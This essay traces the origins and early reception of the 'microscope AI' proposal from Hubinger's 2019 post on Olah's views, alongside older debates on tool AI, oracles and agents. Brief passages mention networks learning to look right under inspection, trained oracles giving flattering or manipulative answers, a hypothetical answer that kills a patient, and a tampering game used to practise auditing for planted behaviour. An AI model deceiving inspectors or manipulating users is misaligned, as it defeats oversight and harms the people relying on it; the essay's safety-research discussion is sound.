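# Microscope AI in 2019: where the idea came from and how it was first received

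## What was proposed in November 2019?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a very capable machine-learning system without letting that system act. People train a network to predict data, examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and then use that knowledge themselves. The network does not need to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, presented the idea to others in his field on 1 November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post published under his username, evhub (2019). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) The post describes the views of Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied what goes on inside neural networks. Only a few paragraphs of the long post discuss microscope AI.

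### Predictors, agents, tools and oracles

A neural network is a large collection of numbers that a training program gradually adjusts until the network does well at some task. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, which are encoded somewhere in the numbers. A network trained only to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the label of a photograph, is a predictive model. The best-known example at the time was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Olah's group did much of its work on InceptionV1, an older network that names the object in a picture.

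An agent, by contrast, chooses actions in the world to pursue a goal. Researchers in 2019 mostly built agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked. Much of the fear about advanced AI is about agents, because an agent with a flawed goal will act on it, whereas people can ignore the bad predictions of a predictor with a flawed picture of the world.

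Hubinger himself was also worried about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search for ways to reach a goal even though nobody programmed them to. Earlier in 2019, he and four co-authors had published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about the possibility that training might produce such models. In a footnote to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he remarked that agent-like set-ups seem much more prone to producing them.

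One older answer to the danger was to build tool AIs, which compute something useful for a person but take no action themselves. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives two examples of what people have in mind. A network might learn from a large set of chemical structures, labelled by whether they proved to be useful drugs, and then sort new structures into promising and unpromising ones, while doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients. Or a system might work like Google Maps, which finds a better route than any person could but does not control traffic lights or steer cars. An oracle, a similar kind of system, answers people's questions.

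Tools and oracles both give a person an output, such as a list of drug candidates, a route or an answer, and leave the person to act on it. A person using microscope AI wants whatever the network had to learn to produce good outputs, rather than the outputs themselves. Finding that out requires interpretability, which means examining a trained network's internal parts to work out what it has learned. Many writers in 2019 called this transparency.

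### A post about somebody else's opinions

Olah worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI. He had worked on several well-known interpretability projects, including DeepDream, which exaggerates the patterns a vision network detects in a photograph, and Feature Visualization, which generates images that most strongly activate a given part of a network. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and founded *Distill*, an online journal meant to earn researchers academic credit for explaining machine-learning systems as well as for building them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since described Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. Amodei saw much of that work first-hand at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and admits that this colours his account.

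Olah had not written down how he thought all this might bear on the safety of advanced AI, so Hubinger did. Hubinger was an interested outsider to interpretability, and by the following May he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He described the exercise as trying on a hat. He already had a "Paul Christiano hat" and a "Scott Garrabrant hat", meaning that he could imitate the outlooks of those two safety researchers well enough to reason from them, and he wanted to give other people a Chris Olah hat.

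The text is second-hand. Hubinger opened by warning that it came out of a lot of back-and-forth with Olah but was Hubinger's interpretation, and that Olah might not hold every view in it. In a review about a year later, a reader with the username orthonormal called the content very valuable and described the genre as "weird intellectual ghostwriting".

Hubinger's post is a quite reliable record of what Olah thought. In the most upvoted comment under it, Olah thanked Hubinger and called the post "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He added two qualifications. Where the ideas seemed new to safety researchers, he wanted the credit to go to a wider circle around *Distill*, and he said the term "microscope AI" itself was Nick Cammarata's. He also said he was speaking for himself, since not everyone in that circle would agree with him, especially about safety and strategy. The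 post therefore shouldn't be read as a plan of OpenAI's or even of the Clarity team's. The wording is Hubinger's rather than Olah's, which matters a little when people argue over it to decide what exactly a microscope is.

### The last of four uses

Hubinger's main question to Olah was how interpretability could help with safety at all. Olah had four answers, which *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists in his order of importance.

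- **Auditing.** Before releasing a system, its developers inspect it, and if it has learned something dangerous they throw it away and start again. The Clarity team practised on a game in which one researcher tampers with a network, so that pictures containing both a dog and a cat come out as rifles, say, and another has to find the change from the network's insides alone.
- **Deliberate design.** Researchers who understand why their models work could build them on purpose, instead of trying many tricks and keeping whichever scores best. They might also start to notice how much they do not understand.
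- **Feedback on process.** Trainers could reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as a teacher marks a pupil's working. The danger, which Olah and his co-authors had already pointed out, is that the network learns to look right under inspection.
- **Microscopes.** People could use the trained network as a source of knowledge and not build the agent.

Microscopes came last of the four routes, which reflects doubt about them. Olah thought they were unlikely to compete with agents, and Hubinger reported that he was mostly betting on the other three.

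Auditing, design and feedback all improve an AI system, so a company that plans to sell an agent could use any of them. A company that adopted microscope AI would have to give up building the agent, or at least postpone it. Olah raised the possibility anyway because he felt that safety researchers talked a great deal about avoiding a race to the bottom, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents despite the dangers. Hubinger added that no universal law requires anyone to build agents, and that they look inevitable largely because many of the people who think about AGI see them as the shortest path to it.

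### How it was meant to work

The procedure itself fits into one sentence of the post. It has four steps, and they are not equally easy.

First, somebody trains a model on a large amount of data, solely to reduce its prediction error. The model doesn't act in an environment or receive rewards. The approach assumes that predicting rich data well requires some representation of whatever produced the data. For example, a network that can predict the next word of medical papers very well has probably learned some medicine.

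Then researchers inspect the model. Vision networks, which the Clarity team studies, give the clearest examples of what they find. A researcher might propose that one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from an earlier neuron that detects wheels and another that detects windows. Hubinger mentions that the team had found many networks that recognise dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merging the two.

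Somebody then has to turn what they found into a statement about the world. This step is easy to overlook, but it is the point of the proposal. If they find that a network handles left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, they have learned about the network but not yet about dogs. Olah remarked in the comments, however, that by studying networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, he had learned more than he ever needed to about which features distinguish one kind of dog from another. No one's decisions depended on this knowledge, but it was about dogs themselves, and it shows that learning about the world from a network was at least possible in 2019 for a subject where a person could check the findings by looking at the pictures.

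Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted much more than lists of features. Planning requires knowing what causes what and how the parts of a thing fit together, so Byrnes hoped researchers would learn to extract these relationships from a network too, and perhaps even build an interface that searches for a causal path to a desired result. Hubinger replied that the Clarity team was working on this kind of thing.

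Finally, people use what they have learned to decide what to do. Suppose researchers examine a network that has learned a great deal of biology and find signs of a cause of Alzheimer's disease. They could then design a treatment and run a trial without using the network again. Hubinger allowed for two versions of this step, one with a human in the loop and one "in some automated way", where another program acts on the insight. In the automated version, no person stands between the insight and the action, so part of the system chooses actions by itself and begins to look like the agent that microscope AI was supposed to replace.

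Half a year later, Hubinger (2020) included the proposal among the schemes compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The core idea was the same, but he now described the goal as producing high-quality knowledge to inform important decisions, instead of building powerful systems that make those decisions themselves. He also added a check that the 2019 version lacked. While researchers inspect the model for knowledge, they also look for optimization, meaning any internal search for ways to reach a goal, and stop if they find it. Inspection was therefore meant to guard against the model as well as to learn from it. Hubinger left open whether anyone could clearly distinguish optimizing from merely modelling.

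### Google Translate, from the outside and from the inside

Olah liked to explain the distinction with Google Translate. People ordinarily use it as a tool or an oracle, typing in a sentence and reading the translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system must contain to translate as well as it does.

Translation offers an example of the contrast, though not one that Hubinger or Olah used. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, so a system that translates Turkish into English has to pick one of the three every time, and it learns some way of picking during training. The ordinary user sees the English sentence but not how the pronoun was chosen. Somebody with the interface would see what the choice depends on. It might depend on a woman mentioned two sentences earlier, or only on the fact that doctors are usually "he" in the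 training texts. Either discovery would be useful to a linguist.

The same case shows a limit on what microscope AI can reveal. The network learned from texts, so its knowledge is first of all about texts. If those texts are biased, the network learned that bias too, and the person examining it has to work out whether a given regularity reflects the world or the way people write about it.

Nobody had such an interface in 2019, and Hubinger did not sketch one. The example describes what success would be, but not how to achieve it. Google Translate was an existing product that its makers had trained to produce translations, a fact that turned out to matter in the comments. As Olah described it, the microscope gives access to knowledge already inside that product.

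### A kind of machine or a way of using one?

A commenter called Ofer asked what a microscope is, and whether there was an unstated assumption that agents trained by reinforcement learning are more dangerous than models trained only on data. Since the post contrasted microscopes with oracles, Ofer also asked whether Olah might mean a smaller or restricted model that people could know to be safe.

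Olah agreed with the assumption, as he thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns. For the contrast with oracles, he pointed to another commenter, Gurkenglas, whose account he called very eloquent and close to his own reasons. Gurkenglas wrote that an oracle answers questions, while a microscope builds an internal model of a situation it is shown, which people then extract by reading its innards. On this account, somebody has to give an oracle an incentive to answer usefully, whereas "microscopes cannot help but understand".

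Ofer was not persuaded, because a microscope needs training too. If it is trained to guess the next word of a text, it looks just as "incentivized to give useful answers" as an oracle, with "what is the next word?" as the question. Ofer thought a microscope differs in how people use it after training, when they study its insides and don't use its outputs.

Ofer is right about the definition, and Olah's own illustration is the best evidence for it. The network behind Google Translate is an oracle to a tourist who reads its translations and would be a microscope to a linguist who studied its insides, even though its parameters would be the same. Other readers noted that researchers could train an agent by reinforcement learning, never connect it to anything, and examine what it had learned, which would make it a microscope by any sensible standard. Microscope AI is therefore any trained model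 that people value for what they learn by inspecting its insides, however they built it.

Gurkenglas also overstated the case for understanding. A predictive model learns whatever reduces its errors, which may be a rough shortcut. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah believed that moderately capable vision networks use confused concepts that do not quite match the real thing.

Gurkenglas had a point, though, and Byrnes stated it more exactly. If a company trains an oracle on whether its users like the answers, training favours answers that users like, including flattering or misleading ones. Training doesn't shape the insides of a next-word predictor in this way, because it doesn't depend on what an interpretability researcher will later make of them. Byrnes thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that the system does not model the consequences of its own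 outputs, and so cannot manipulate anyone through them, and that the only way to secure this feature was for people to build the interface separately, by hand, instead of letting training produce it. Hubinger agreed that he wanted this property, and said it was what he meant by "myopia" in his own work.

Byrnes did not think the advantage Gurkenglas had noticed was unique to microscopes. Byrnes used "oracle" to mean any system that people use to help answer their questions, including microscopes, and some other oracles could have the same feature. The advantage is real, but it comes from how people train the model and build the interface, not from calling the model a microscope. Ofer concluded that people should use only safe training procedures to make their microscopes, and the discussion moved on to whether any procedure for training a very capable model is safe.

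### How readers took it

Hubinger published the post on the Alignment Forum, which is part of a larger forum, LessWrong. Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, curated the post, which put it at the top of the front page and sent it to subscribers by email. It was later included in the "Best of LessWrong 2019" selection, which followed a community review in which 88 voters assessed 116 posts, according to the *2019 Review* results. The post was not among the top fifteen in the votes of the site's more established users, where *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger co-wrote, came second. Forum writers were still linking to the Olah post in February 2026.

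Very little of this was about microscopes. In the curation note, Pace praises the material on designing systems deliberately, on how interpretability might scale and on changing the direction of the field, but doesn't mention microscopes. Of the thirty-odd comments on the Alignment Forum, nine touch on microscopes, and Olah or Hubinger wrote three of those. The longest argument was about whether understanding AI systems better would help people build dangerous ones sooner. Wei Dai, another reader, asked what it would mean to turn a network into readable code that was faithful to it, and Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied. Olah explained why he was more hopeful than others that networks could be understood. One reader wondered what microscopes might do for biology, neuroscience or physics, where an explanation is often more useful than a prediction alone.

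Daniel Filan gave the most considered assessment a year later, in a long review of evhub's post for the 2019 selection. Filan accepted the first three uses as good reasons to work on interpretability and was "intrigued but less convinced" by microscope AI.

The silence about microscopes is unsurprising, because Hubinger had put them fourth and reported that Olah himself had little confidence in them. Readers spent their time on the other things, and those who praised the post were mostly praising interpretability. As a result, the proposal began to spread with little scrutiny.

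### Other microscopes

The name has caused some confusion because two well-known projects later used nearly the same name for different things. In 2020 OpenAI released OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of pictures showing what each significant layer and neuron responds to in eight commonly studied vision networks. It was meant to let researchers check each other's claims about a neuron in seconds instead of minutes. Olah, Cammarata and Goh all contributed to it, which probably added to the confusion. In a later forum discussion, a reader asked whether "microscope AI" meant this collection, and the people who had used the phrase explained that they meant the 2019 proposal. In 2025 Anthropic, which Olah had since co-founded, began using the term "AI microscope" for its methods of tracing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

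Both of those are instruments for looking at a model. In microscope AI, the model itself is the instrument, and people use it to study whatever its training data describe, such as languages, dogs or diseases. The two senses are related, because using a network as a microscope requires some way to see inside it, and a collection like OpenAI's provides one. But a researcher who uses that collection to establish that a neuron detects cars has learned something about how InceptionV1 works, and hasn't yet learned anything new about cars.

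## Where did the idea and its name come from?

Microscope AI combined two older ideas. Olah and other researchers interested in visualization had been using neural networks to learn about data since at least 2015. People who worried about advanced AI had been arguing since at least 2012 about whether a very capable system had to be an agent.

### A map of Wikipedia

Olah published the essay *Visualizing Representations* on 16 January 2015 and did most of the work for it as an intern in Google's deep learning group. He wanted to see what a neural network does to the data passing through it. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, which researchers call a representation of the data. In one of Olah's networks, an image of a handwritten digit entered as 784 numbers, one per pixel, and the next layer turned them into 100.

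A list of 100 numbers marks a point in 100-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. So Olah used dimensionality reduction, a group of techniques that place such points on a flat map while preserving some of their arrangement. The different digits overlapped when he mapped them from their raw pixels, but they separated into much clearer groups when he mapped them from the network's middle layer, because the network had been trained to distinguish them.

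Olah then tried the same thing on Wikipedia. Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado at Google had trained a network to predict which words appear in a piece of text, and the network produced a list of numbers for every article in the English edition in the process. When Olah mapped a random sample of the articles, a large share fell into a few big clusters: sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports cluster surprised him until he realised that individual athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments often have their own articles. He found smaller clusters inside the big ones, for tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins.

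Those are facts about Wikipedia, but another of Olah's maps mostly revealed a fact about a network. It showed how a system that translated English into French represented whole English sentences. The sentences were grouped largely by their first word, which Olah and his colleagues hadn't expected. He suggested that the first English word might be the most important one at that moment, because the network was about to produce the first French word.

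Olah compared this work to looking through a telescope. Astronomers learn something about the telescope from how it magnifies the night sky, but the remarkable thing is what they learn about the stars. Similarly, people learned about networks from the maps, and at least as much about the data. He added that people mostly notice a telescope when something is wrong with it, such as a scratch on a lens. By this analogy, the Wikipedia map showed something about the data, while the clusters of sentences were closer to showing a flaw in the network.

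One of the essay's examples comes especially close to microscope AI, because the finding came entirely from numbers inside a network, without anyone asking the network a question. Olah took representations of words that Stanford researchers had trained on Wikipedia and subtracted the numbers for "woman" from the numbers for "man". This gave him a direction in the space of words, and he looked for the words furthest along it each way. The most masculine words had to do with the military, leadership and sports, and the most feminine with childbirth, romance, healthcare and entertainment. He stressed that this reflected how people use language, and that he would expect a different result from news reports or nineteenth-century novels. He hoped sociologists might find the technique useful.

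### Does understanding the model mean understanding the data?

Olah concluded from these examples that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Microscope AI depends on a similar claim. If people could understand a network completely and still learn nothing about medicine or language, they would have no reason to look inside it for knowledge.

Olah defended the claim in a footnote. People sometimes asked him why researchers didn't use more understandable methods, such as support vector machines, an older and mathematically simpler way of sorting data into classes. He answered that people understand support vector machines but don't understand how to recognise objects by sight. If a support vector machine could recognise objects, he argued, people would understand how it is done, so support vector machines must be unable to do it. He said he was "pretty serious"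 about this view but didn't mean it as a proof.

The footnote conflates two kinds of understanding. Somebody can know exactly how support vector machines work and have no idea what a particular one has learned from a million photographs. The main claim is more convincing, but only if the understanding is fairly complete. A person could learn almost nothing about English or French from the first-word clusters, for instance.

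Olah's essay already used microscopes as an example of an instrument that brings something within reach of human senses. Olah quoted Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, who was answering the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that there might be thoughts people cannot think. Victor replied that people cannot see cells or galaxies either, so they build microscopes and telescopes, and that they could build tools for unthinkable thoughts too. Olah pointed out that a microscope's task is easy, because very small things still look like things. Most complicated data don't look like anything to a person, and he thought learned representations might be essential to making such data understandable.

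He called the map of Wikipedia a starting point and was not sure it was very useful.

### A tool for drawing bold letters

Olah said that the writer and researcher Michael Nielsen had persuaded him to take interactive visualization seriously and had particularly influenced the passage about unthinkable thoughts. Nearly three years later, Nielsen and Shan Carter, an interactive graphics specialist, published their own version of the idea in *Distill*. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017), they asked how machine learning could give people new ways to think. Their main example was a tool for changing fonts.

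The tool uses a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of one letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The network learned to draw a close approximation from only 40, so it had to find a compact description of what fonts have in common.

To make a bold version of a font, a designer gives the tool examples of bold and ordinary fonts. The tool averages the bold fonts' lists of 40 numbers to get a list *b*, and averages the ordinary fonts' lists to get *n*. Carter and Nielsen call the difference, *b* − *n*, the bolding vector. If *z* is the list for the designer's own font, the tool draws the font described by *z* + *a*(*b* − *n*), where *a* sets how bold the result is. The same method with different examples makes a font italic or narrower, or adds serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters.

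If a program makes a capital A bold by adding pixels around its edges, the enclosed space at the top soon fills in. The font tool instead moves the bar of the A down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. The network learned this rule from the examples, without anyone programming it in.

The results were crude. Bolding a letter too far made its edges rough and its serifs disappear, and many of the fonts lacked the tail on the capital Q. Carter and Nielsen also warned that such models learn things that are wrong. In some models of faces, making a face smile also made it look more feminine, because women in the training pictures were smiling more often than men.

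The rule about enclosed space is a good example of what a microscope is supposed to find, but people could see it in the letters the tool drew and in professionally designed fonts, and did not find it by reading the network's parameters. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the principle was "merely implicit in the model". They said it would be better if the model could identify its important principles and present them explicitly, but wrote that this was a long way off.

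### Handing over a task or changing how people think

Carter and Nielsen contrasted their project with what they called cognitive outsourcing, in which a person gives a computer a problem and gets an answer back. For example, the computer works out where an artillery shell will land, or the best move in a game of Go. They noted that in visions of future AI, this often takes the form of an oracle that can solve a large class of problems better than people can.

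Their alternative was cognitive transformation, in which people take something from the machine into their own thinking. People already think with inventions such as words, maps and algebra. In 1637 Descartes showed how to express geometry in algebra, which changed how people thought about both. Software can also change how people think, on a smaller scale. An experienced Photoshop user might think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, which nobody could have thought of before the program existed. Someone who uses the font tool for long enough might likewise start to think about boldness separately from any one font, and about how it changes the inside of an A.

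Carter and Nielsen hoped that a powerful enough model might contain ideas beyond those that people had discovered. For example, someone exploring a model trained on paintings from before cubism might discover cubism. They thought this was beyond the models of 2017 but a worthwhile aspiration. They compared it to how physicists in 1924 used existing theories to predict a new state of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate.

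Neither the 2015 essay nor the 2017 one claims that advanced AI might be dangerous. Olah worried that computers would come to handle whole kinds of data that people could not understand. Carter and Nielsen worried about learned prejudice, but otherwise mostly about how little attention AI researchers paid to interfaces. They mentioned that machines might one day exceed people at most or all intellectual tasks, but only to argue that expanding human thought would still be worthwhile. *Visualizing Representations* was a proposal about visualization in 2015, but people who read it after 2019 can easily see a safety proposal in it, because evhub quotes the telescope passage as a statement of the microscope vision.

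### Who should get the credit?

In a comment under evhub's post, Olah credited Cammarata with the name and wrote that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea. He didn't say when Cammarata came up with the name or why it refers to a microscope.

Other records suggest that Olah's generous account is accurate. Victor, whom Olah had quoted in 2015, read a draft of Carter and Nielsen's essay and wrote a response to it, *Is this the civilization we really want?* (2017). The author list of *Zoom In* (2020), an introduction to their work on the connections between neurons, shows that Carter, Cammarata and Olah were all at OpenAI and publishing together by March 2020. But Olah did write the earliest of these essays, and microscope AI depends most on its central claim.

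### Karnofsky's case for tools

The argument about agents began with a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published it in 2012. In one part, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent and had hardly discussed the possibility of a tool.

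Karnofsky described agents and tools as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and which other actions scored well. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in practically all existing software, and so could leave out the step that acts.

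He also distinguished tools from the oracles that the institute had discussed. He took a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom to mean that an oracle was an agent that people had trapped in a box and hoped to control. A tool had no goal of its own, so people could look at its reasoning and predictions without fearing that it was deliberately misleading them.

This last point is close to microscope AI, but Karnofsky was picturing a program whose designers could find the calculation in the code and write a clear report of it. A neural network's reasoning isn't laid out in this way. Karnofsky also said he was not highly confident that intelligence always involves separate steps for scoring actions and carrying them out.

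### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle" and argued that it sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. He argued that a working version would need four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wanted, one to model the world, one to search for plans, and one to explain the chosen plan to the user.

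He concentrated on the explanation. If a chess computer tells its user to move a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a system recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as it should. The designers might respond by requiring answers that the user can understand, but then the system would choose its words according to their effect on a person, and it would matter a great deal which effect it aimed for.

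Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The system did nothing but answer. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. He thought building one would take much the same skills as building a safe agent.

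He also thought Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. Some programs act without human approval, such as those that adjust a car's fuel mixture or buy and sell stocks within microseconds, but the programs people notice are the ones that make suggestions to them.

This was a strong reply to Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive. Somebody has to decide what makes a good explanation, and a system that searches hard for explanations that meet that standard may find some that its designers would hate. The reply is weaker against a system that doesn't explain anything.

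Bostrom discussed both designs two years later in the book *Superintelligence*. He thought an oracle was relatively easy to confine, since its owners could, for example, restrict it to yes-or-no answers or compare the answers of several oracles. But he also thought it would give its owners great power and little protection against using it foolishly. He warned that a tool running a powerful search for anything that satisfies a formal test might find a solution that passes the test in a dangerous way, and that the search itself might come to involve planning.

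### Drexler and optional agents

In 2019, before Hubinger's post, the engineer Eric Drexler published the most thorough argument that nobody had to build a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would perform a limited task, such as designing a spacecraft or driving a car, and one would develop new services. Together they could do everything people wanted from a general agent, including improving AI itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and risky ones that rewrite themselves would be optional.

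A footnote in evhub's post names Drexler's report as a notable exception to the common view that agents are the shortest path to AGI. Drexler's view therefore supports the post's, but the footnote doesn't show that the idea of a microscope came from him, and nothing in Olah's statement of credit suggests that it did.

Drexler's favourite example of a safe service was translation, which Olah also used to explain microscope AI. A superb translation system might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler argued that this knowledge would not make the system dangerous, because it takes in one text, produces another and then stops. Training it for quality and efficiency would discourage it from spending computation on anything else. Drexler saw the translation as the useful product, whereas Olah thought people should look for the knowledge behind it.

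They also differed over how well anyone had to understand the systems. Drexler thought deep-learning systems might remain opaque, and proposed controls that would work anyway. Developers could limit what information a system receives, how large it is and what it remembers between tasks, and could have separate systems check each other's work. He didn't claim these controls would remove the danger. He wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make agents easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it.

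### What was new in 2019?

Before Hubinger wrote his post, people had already used a network's internal representations to learn about data, and had argued that a powerful AI need not act. His post combined these ideas. If the valuable part of a model is the knowledge inside it, people can get that value without using the model's output.

The earlier safety proposals all relied on the output of a trained system. Karnofsky's tool produces a report, an oracle produces an answer, and Drexler's services produce whatever the customer ordered. Even the font tool has to draw letters. Microscope AI uses the model's output only during training. Of the four parts on Yudkowsky's list, it needs only the model of the world. It does not have to model what its users want or search for plans, and people do the explaining with interpretability tools.

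Olah had already ignored the output in 2015, because he found the maps more interesting. *Visualizing Representations* describes the networks behind the word and Wikipedia maps as doing contrived tasks that nobody cared about, such as predicting which words were in an article, in order to create good representations. This way of working was therefore at least four years old in 2019, when he and Hubinger gave a new reason for it. They suggested that people might do the same with a very powerful system because it could be safer than building an agent.

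The change made interpretability much more important, because microscope AI is useless if nobody can understand what the model has learned. If the map of Wikipedia had turned out to be unreadable, Olah would have lost only a good illustration. Drexler's controls are meant to work even on systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect, and a user of Karnofsky's tool could at least try out a recommendation without knowing where it came from.

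## Could microscopes compete with agents?

A company that gives up its model's output also gives up most of what customers would pay for. Olah knew this and pointed Hubinger to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In that essay, Gwern argues that people cannot get the full benefit of powerful AI from systems that only compute and advise, because agents act faster than any system that includes a person and learn better by choosing what to learn from. The essay is about tools, so only some of it applies to microscopes.

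### Waiting for the human

Gwern begins with Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time, and the machine's share of the work becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

which never exceeds 1/*h*, however fast the machine is. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision at a high-frequency trading firm. Better software can at most double that firm's speed, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit. As the machine improves, the person takes up more and more of the remaining time. Eventually a firm may prefer a system that is worse in other ways, just to be rid of the delay.

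People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern's essay, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

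Gwern also makes the economic argument that customers want things done for them. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination and would be glad not to drive. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author said this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Gwern concedes that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

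Microscopes seem even less able than tools to compete with agents. A driver can check a tool's suggested route in seconds, whereas a microscope's user must first find out what the network has learned about roads. But this delay matters only if it is long compared with the rest of the work. If a clinical trial of an Alzheimer's drug takes five years, spending a month inspecting a network beforehand adds less than two per cent. A month would be far too long for a trading firm, which has to respond quickly to changes in price.

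### Do agents learn better too?

The other half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is more original. Gwern argues that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also ignores that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, both of which Gwern admits.

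Gwern's more convincing evidence is a long list of choices that a system can make while it learns or computes. A network can give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, a technique called attention, or spend longer on hard cases. A program can choose which examples to train a network on, or design the network itself. A system can also request new data, or act in the world and observe the results.

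A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which an alloy cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests random temperatures, it needs about a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes only ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples or log(1/ε) chosen ones. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem. The gains are smaller in ordinary statistical experiments, although a well-chosen design can still beat a naive one by 50% or more.

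Gwern's best example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Go programs trained only on human games can also fail against strategies so bad that no human uses them, because the resulting positions never appear in the data.

Someone building a microscope AI could use many of the techniques in this catalogue. GPT-2 used attention throughout, yet it only predicted words. A predictor designed by a search program is still a predictor. Choosing training examples from a fixed collection is very different from taking actions in the world.

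A predictor trained on a fixed set of medical papers cannot run experiments to answer the questions those papers leave open. People can run the experiments and add the results to the data, but then learning is again limited to a human pace. Developers could instead study an agent that had learned by acting in a simulation, but they would first have to build that agent, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

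One argument for microscopes is that reinforcement learning is inefficient. As Hubinger pointed out in 2020, a system has to collect new data by acting and often learns little from each attempt. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But developers have since combined it with prediction, training a network to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to make it act. A company that has trained a predictor good enough to study has therefore already done much of the work of building an agent, and the agent will probably make money sooner.

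### Olah's concession

Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. According to evhub, he thought agents would be more competitive "at least by default" and was betting mainly on his other three uses for interpretability, though he hadn't entirely given up hope for microscopes.

The post describes two situations in which microscopes might be able to compete with agents. In one, the machine-learning community makes understanding its models a main goal. In the other, the community stays much as it was, but interpretability tools become very good and the largest AI coalition is far ahead of the next. That lead would let the coalition use microscopes "for quite some time", perhaps until somebody works out how to make agents safe, or until the coalition's position is too strong to challenge. Hubinger doesn't explicitly attribute this second scenario to Olah, so it may be partly his own.

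The second scenario requires persuading far fewer people. But the coalition must first get ahead of rivals who are free to build agents, and a lead only gives it time. It would probably have to gain that lead by ordinary methods and then forgo the agents it could build.

### Changing what researchers get credit for

For the first scenario, Olah wanted a field in which researchers improved their models by understanding them, and in which many people worked only on recording what models do. They might, for instance, catalogue the circuits (small groups of connected neurons with a recognisable function) that appear in different networks. In a footnote to the post, evhub remarks that this cataloguing would in effect be microscope use, and might make microscope AI more practical.

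Some of the researchers would have to come from machine learning itself. Olah thought interpretability could attract groups that lacked the computing power to train the largest models, since they could still do important work by studying those models. He believed that plenty of easy discoveries remained and that the work was closer to traditional science than chasing benchmark scores was. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already trace connections in animal brains or interactions between proteins. They would bring their standards of evidence and their instincts about circuits, and they would find experiments much easier to run than in their own fields. He thought they could get funding, too.

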